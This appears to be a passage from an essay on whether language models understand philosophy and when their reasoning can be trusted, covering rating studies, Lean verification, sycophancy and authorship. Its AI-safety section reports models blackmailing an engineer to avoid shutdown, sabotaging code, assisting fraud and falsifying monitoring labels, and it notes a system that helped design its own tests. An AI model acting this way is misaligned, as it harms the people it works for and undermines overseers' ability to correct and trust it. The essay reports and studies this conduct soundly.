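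The reports could also show whether an entrant told the model what was wrong with a draft or only asked it to look again, and whether the same procedure worked on several topics. If essays that needed little guidance did as well as those that needed a lot, that would suggest the models supplied most of the philosophical judgement.

These reports have a weakness, since the entrants write them. Someone who rewrote the central argument may remember it as light editing. The prizes for creative methods could also encourage entrants to use elaborate procedures when we would learn more about the model from a simple one. Complete records of the prompts and drafts would be better evidence than summaries.

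### Sixteen scholars and a rising standard

The judges will know that models wrote the essays, and this may affect what they look for. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, give the details of the three-year study of philosophers' shifting standards, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Some of the 16 participants were students, and four had dropped out by the final year. Each year the participants proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish a human from a machine. Eleven philosophers, all with doctorates, each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on criteria that they had drawn up together. The average scores were:

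| Year | Model | Model's answers | Philosophers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six criteria. Its lead was largest for coherence, at 4.7 to 4.0, and smallest for originality, at 3.8 to 3.6.

In the 2023 interviews, one professor recalled having dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". A year later most participants treated AI as a useful assistant, for instance for collecting philosophers' definitions of the sublime. By 2025 one participant thought it spotted formal fallacies more reliably than some students, but the group had become firmer in denying that it could think philosophically. They now said philosophy also required lived experience, commitment to values and a willingness to question the framework of a problem.

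The ratings strengthen the suspicion that the participants raised their standards once the model had met them. In the interviews they denied that AI was original, yet in the blind ratings they scored its answers slightly higher for originality than the philosophers' answers. The published version of the study calls this "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the participants did not update their beliefs as the model's results improved. A more charitable reading is that seeing a machine write good answers made them realise that they valued more in philosophy than good answers. Weinberg suspects that there is some truth in both readings.

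The scores are inconclusive. A lead of 0.2 for originality, from about a dozen raters, could easily be due to chance. The philosophers also may not have tried very hard, since participants received only 40 yuan a year, or less than six dollars.

One participant attacked the model's argument for free will by trying to show that it led to an absurd conclusion, and the model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. This complaint is about whether the model grasped the argument. The blind ratings don't contradict it, because the researchers started a new session after every question, so the model never had to defend an answer. Researchers could repeat the exchange with a current model, which may well do better.

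Another participant objected that AI cannot feel separated from Kant's "thing-in-itself", the world as it is apart from our experience of it, in the way that people do when life frustrates them. The objection may express something true about why people do philosophy, but anyone who uses it to show that a model has misunderstood Kant's argument has replaced a test of understanding with a test of feeling, which no answer from a model could pass.

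### What philosophers expect and what they doubt

Strohmaier expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, although he concedes that they write badly, tend to dwell on minor technical points and have no well-documented solution to a philosophical problem. He is optimistic because so many philosophical questions depend on one another. An answer in metaphysics may depend on a claim about language, knowledge or physics, and AI systems can follow up far more of these connections than a person can. He predicts that they will find counterexamples to published theories, which they could do by translating the theories into formal language and searching with software. He is most hopeful about fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where a program can often check the result.

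This is plausible for the search itself, since AI has already disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, as Strohmaier points out. The translation is harder to check. A counterexample to a formal version of Singer's fourth premise refutes Singer only if the formal version captures what he meant by "morally significant", and no program can verify that.

Jonathan Weisberg expects less ingenuity from the technology but thinks its effects have nearly arrived. In *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), a post on News For Wombats, P. D. Magnus quotes Weisberg's claim that a few hours and a little guidance are enough to produce "the kind of papers that make up 95% of what we publish", and calls it hyperbole. Magnus objects that philosophers care about what Descartes actually wrote, while models are poor at keeping to the exact words of a source. This is a weakness in a model working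 from memory, but less of one if the text is in its prompt. Weisberg's claim is also partly about the papers philosophers publish. If most of them make a small move in a familiar debate, a model could write them without being able to handle an unfamiliar debate.

Weinberg reports that AI-generated submissions have already flooded some journals, and that editors of leading philosophy journals will meet in New York on 3 and 4 April 2027 to discuss a common response. Easwaran, one of the competition's judges, doubts that such a large and varied profession can or should coordinate.

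Much of the dispute is about what philosophy is for. Goldstein told readers of his post that he aims to discover new and important truths, and that using AI well helps philosophers find more of them. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman answers that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and will never build up a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is closer to literature, so it matters whose voice a work expresses, and that philosophy depends on conversation with other people. He also doubts that software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation, which he thinks presuppose human feelings.

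Several readers disagreed. One argued that Kaufman's history has a selection effect, because questions that philosophers make real progress on, such as whether matter consists of atoms, tend to become part of science. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers accumulate results even without agreeing on conclusions, since they learn which arguments fail and why. Much of this work is trying one objection after another until one succeeds, and he expects AI to excel at it because it is largely mechanical. But somebody still has to recognise which objection succeeds, and Claude Opus 4 got that wrong about Aunt Dahlia.

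Kaufman could be right about the value of philosophy but wrong about what models can do. If philosophy is a form of self-expression, a model might follow every step of an argument and still have nothing of its own to express. One reader made the related point that even if philosophy aims at truth, philosophers may gain something from working it out themselves that they would lose by delegating. That would be a reason not to hand the work to a model, however well it understands the arguments.

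In the discussion, one commenter argued at length that AI can have a legitimate place in philosophy without being a philosopher. Another reader ran the comment through a detection program, Pangram 4.0, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. The commenter replied that even if this were correct, it would not make any of the sentences false or any of the inferences fail. That is true, and readers could assess the comment's reasoning without knowing where it came from. But they could not tell from the comment alone whether its author, human or AI, would be able to answer further objections.

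## When to trust a model's philosophical reasoning

People trust a bridge engineer because she understands how the bridge carries its load and can explain it, because her earlier bridges are still standing, or because another engineer has checked her calculations. Whether language models understand philosophical arguments is disputed, but people could rely on the models' arguments without settling that dispute if the arguments could be checked or the models had a good enough record.

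### A proof that nobody had to understand

In mathematics, checking can be enough. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions:

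1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

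*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check, which found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden assumption. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they could follow it, and they did not have to decide whether Claude understood it.

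The checks still needed some human judgement, because no program can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. But the statement is short, and experts had agreed on it before the proof existed.

### What a checker cannot settle in philosophy

A philosopher could write Singer's argument in Lean, and Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows. But Lean has no axioms about famine or duty, so she would have to add Singer's four premises as assumptions. The kind of check that found only standard axioms behind the Riemann hypothesis would list those premises, which are the claims philosophers dispute. Lean would also accept the argument about trimming the neighbours' hedges, since it has the same form.

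A formal version can also hide a shift in meaning. Someone might accept premise 3, that well-off people can give up luxuries without sacrificing anything morally significant, because she takes "morally significant" to mean something weighty, such as her health. She might accept premise 4 because she takes the phrase there to cover any moral cost, including a broken promise. If the formal version uses one symbol for both meanings, Lean will confirm that the argument is valid, even though she wouldn't accept both premises if the phrase meant the same thing in each. The concepts may also be badly chosen. An argument that divides all spending into necessities and luxuries can be valid even if some spending, such as a child's piano lessons, is neither.

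*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) presents Pensatura, a prototype AI system for philosophy, as a step towards "philosophy on demand". Clay is developing it with Caleb Ontiveros. The system divides a question among AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and it saves the results so that they can be used or challenged in later inquiries. Each saved argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Objections can target that claim directly, which is useful because many philosophical arguments aren't meant to be strictly valid. The system uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized.

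This should make mistakes easier to find, because a reader who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to a particular premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. The prototype's tools for assessing probabilities have the same limitation. Suppose someone gives each of Singer's four premises a probability of 0.9. The probability that all four are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if the premises are independent, and at least 0.6 even if they aren't. A program can check this arithmetic, but the 0.9 for premise 4 is still somebody's judgement.

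In one of Clay's examples, a laboratory has to decide how much authority an AI research system should have, although the system had a hand in designing its own tests. A checker could confirm that a pass means little if the system made the tests too easy. Someone would still have to find out whether it did, and decide how much risk is acceptable.

The prototype already uses about 2 billion tokens a day. If a thousandth of that ended up in its record, people would have some fifteen books a day to check. Other AI tasks would have to do most of the checking, and their judgement of premises would need justifying too. Clay asks philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success, so even its developers have not settled that question. Weinberg, who introduced the post, doubts the underlying idea that philosophy is a matter of supplying answers.

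### Unified principles and shortcuts

Since a checker can't judge the premises, readers have to rely partly on whoever proposed them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people have a concept of understanding because it helps them decide whom to trust and learn from. A track record takes time to assemble and mostly covers routine conditions, and two people with the same record may perform very differently in a new situation. It is quicker to ask someone to explain a principle, handle a hard case or say what would happen if something were different.

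Queloz and Beckmann think that the understanding people value most consists of a few principles that cover many cases. They measure how economically a model M, meaning someone's internal picture of a subject, accounts for some data D:

total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of a full description of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of a description of what the model fails to predict in the data. LOOK-UP has a large L(M) because its table needs a new entry for every time of fall. EQUATION has a very small L(M), though its L(D|M) must include corrections for air resistance. A short formula that fits thousands of cases is more likely to fit the next case, because it has little room for details that hold only in the old ones.

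People also have to remember what they understand, show it to others and teach it, which favours simple principles. Training a system only to predict accurately favours them less. Queloz and Beckmann expect such a system to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models can't earn the trust we give to minds with more unified principles. A model mixes general methods with crude cues, so we can't tell from a good answer which of them produced it, or which will produce the next one.

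A defender of models can reply that human experts use shortcuts too, and that we trust them because of their record. Chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, often can't say how they do it. Hatcheries trust them because their sorting turns out to be right when the chicks grow up. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that we also trust machines to make car parts without asking whether they understand anything. It adds that language may be different, and that understanding would not be enough for trust, because a speaker who understands can still deceive.

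Beckmann and Queloz's answer, that people can notice and override their shortcuts, has some force. But their demand for principles is harder to defend in ethics, because they accept in their later paper that a person with practical wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, can understand what a situation calls for without applying explicit rules. If so, failing to reason from a few statable principles does not by itself disqualify a model's moral judgement. The more serious worry is that the model's shortcuts will fail in unfamiliar cases. Researchers can test this by changing the details of a case.

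### A record without an answer key

The chicken sexer has a track record only because people eventually find out which chicks were female. We can't check Singer's fourth premise that way, so a track record in philosophy has to be based on something other than whether past judgments turned out to be correct.

A model's track record could be one of agreement with experts, like the record Cooper and colleagues' ratings provide. This is useful, but experts may share a blind spot, and a model that copied it would score better than one that didn't. A record on questions with definite answers, such as whether an argument is valid or whether Kant wrote a certain sentence, avoids this problem, but success on them may not carry over to judging premises. If a network's understanding is fractured, as Freeborn suggests, a good record in one area is weak evidence about another.

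Specialists could build a better record by trying hard to refute a model's objections and counting how many survive. Philosophers already earn much of their reputation this way, since nobody can count how many of their conclusions are true. The method is good at exposing bad inferences and misreadings, but an objection could survive for decades because everyone shares a mistaken assumption.

Even if a model understood an argument, that wouldn't justify accepting its verdict. A utilitarian and a libertarian may both understand Singer's argument perfectly and still disagree about premise 4. If there is a right answer, one of them is wrong. Their understanding is a reason to trust each of them on what the argument assumes and which premise an objection attacks, but not on whether premise 4 is true. The same would apply to a model that understood the argument equally well. It makes sense to rely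 on a model for the kinds of analysis it has a good record on, and to treat its verdict on a disputed premise as an opinion that is only as good as the reasons for it.

### Authorship as evidence

Readers also judge an argument partly by who wrote it. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a text by an AI lacks a kind of evidence of quality that a text by a human expert has. Nobody has the time or expertise to assess every argument on its merits, so readers rely on other evidence of quality, such as a journal's reputation. Expert authorship is evidence of this sort, because experts choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. Daily Nous quotes Schwitzgebel's argument at length.

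Schwitzgebel thinks this would hold even if the two texts were identical. Similarly, a diagnosis from a doctor deserves more confidence than the same diagnosis from a stranger on a bus, because the doctor is more likely to be right.

Dale E. Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it matters much less whether a human wrote the paper. Another reader answered that published papers vary greatly, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the reviewers. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication. Journals have no public way to verify who wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches.

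The argument also depends on Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think better than language models. This may be true only in some fields, and it could stop being true as models improve. But one reader described a problem that doesn't depend on the average quality of models' work. He used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if he kept at it, but when Claude had written the passage, he no longer knew whether the effort would be worthwhile.

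Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI found it. Four months later, his hypothetical example became real. A 940-page draft by a human author appeared at about the same time as Alpöge's proof, and Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. When people can check an argument thoroughly, its authorship hardly matters. Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest where checking is difficult, as it is in much of philosophy.

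### Flattery and persuasive prose

Chatbots tend to flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. People often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on human ratings can reward a model for agreeing with users. A philosopher who asks about her objection to Singer and a defender of Singer who asks about his reply may each read that their argument is incisive.

Asking a model to be harsh doesn't solve the problem of sycophancy, because a model that finds faults on request is still giving the user what she asked for. She can test it better by submitting the same argument in separate conversations, once as her own and once as an opponent's. If the verdict changes with the stated author, it isn't evidence about the argument. She can also say that she disagrees without giving a reason. If the model then drops a correct point, it is responding to her displeasure.

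Good prose is weak evidence that a model's argument is sound. Suppose a human philosopher publishes 60 per cent of her sound arguments in polished form but only 30 per cent of her unsound ones, because working on the wording often exposes a gap. Learning that one of her arguments is polished then doubles the odds that it is sound. If a model polishes 95 per cent of its arguments whether sound or not, learning that one is polished leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who is used to human authors will therefore overestimate how likely a model's polished argument is to be sound.

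Experience doesn't fully protect people from this sort of mistake. In the Daily Nous discussion, Braham described marking one question in 49 ethics exams, comparing his marks with Claude's, and finding that he had been lenient with elegant handwriting and harsh with scrawls. Prose can mislead more subtly than handwriting, because it affects how a reader thinks about the subject. Schwitzgebel worries that an author's hidden presuppositions may "slip gently into my brain". Claude Opus 4's remark that Aunt Dahlia's first premise "smuggles in" a moral claim is an example, because the verb makes an unproved charge sound like a discovery.

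### Ethical advice and a model's own conduct

These weaknesses matter for AI safety because people ask models for ethical advice and increasingly use them as agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may have to decide whether an instruction is wrong and what to do about it. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 describe models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying the labels used to monitor AI systems and coaching whistleblowers. Some people would defend the coaching on moral grounds, so it matters whether a model that does it can tell good reasons from bad ones.

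There is some evidence that a model's ethical advice and its own conduct are connected. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025 that sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one of these, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave the model different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the bait:

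| Extra training | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right behaviour every time but helped only a little. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. The advice is the most interesting case because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to reply. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and when the researchers left out this step, misconduct rose to 19 per cent.

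The advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, more than training on situations close to the original tests did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues guess that the advice taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The results fit this, but the training may instead have changed the sort of character the model plays, without making it better at weighing reasons. One reason to suspect this is that, in a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of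 their methods work.

Hardly anyone disputes that blackmailing an engineer is wrong, so a model could pass all these tests and still misjudge an objection to Singer. The study measured success by Anthropic's own standards, and did not test whether equally well-written advice based on a mistaken moral view would affect a model's conduct in the same way. If it would, a flaw in a model's ethical reasoning could affect its conduct as well as its advice.

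### Checking one objection

Suppose that a philosopher asks a chatbot for an objection to Singer's argument. It replies, in elegant prose, that aid agencies buy medicine in crates of 1,000 doses. A small gift hardly ever decides whether an agency buys another crate, so it hardly ever prevents any suffering. The chatbot concludes that this refutes Singer's moral principle, premise 4. She could check the objection as follows:

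1. **Restate it plainly.** Agencies buy by the crate. A small gift rarely pays for an extra crate, so it rarely prevents suffering. Therefore premise 4 is false.
2. **Find the premise it attacks.** The objection leaves premise 4 alone, since the man at the pond should still wade in. It attacks premise 2, that well-off people can prevent suffering by giving. The chatbot has named the wrong target, but the objection might still work against the right one.
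3. **Compare it with the text.** Premise 2 could mean that each donor can prevent suffering or only that donors can do so together. She rereads Singer's essay to see which he needs.
4. **Check the facts elsewhere.** She looks at an agency's own reports to find out how it buys medicine, and does not ask the chatbot to confirm its own claim.
5. **Test the inference.** Suppose that a crate costs $1,000 and she gives $10. If the agency's other donations could have left it at any point between one crate and the next, her gift has a 1 per cent chance of paying for an extra crate. It therefore provides ten doses on average, as many as if the agency bought them singly for $1 each. A small chance of making a difference doesn't mean that a gift does no good on average.
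6. **Change a detail.** In a new conversation, she describes a donor who pays for a whole crate and asks whether the objection applies. It shouldn't. If the chatbot says that it does, it is probably repeating a stock objection.
7. **Remove the flattery.** She submits her plain version twice more, once as her own idea and once as an opponent's, and asks each time for the strongest reply. She keeps any good reasons and ignores the praise.
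8. **Judge what remains.** As worded, premise 4 applies when we can prevent something very bad, and a $10 gift will probably prevent nothing. Singer could reword premises 2 and 4 to cover a small chance of preventing a great deal of suffering. She then has to decide whether the new premise 4 is as plausible as the old one, and no proof checker can decide that for her.
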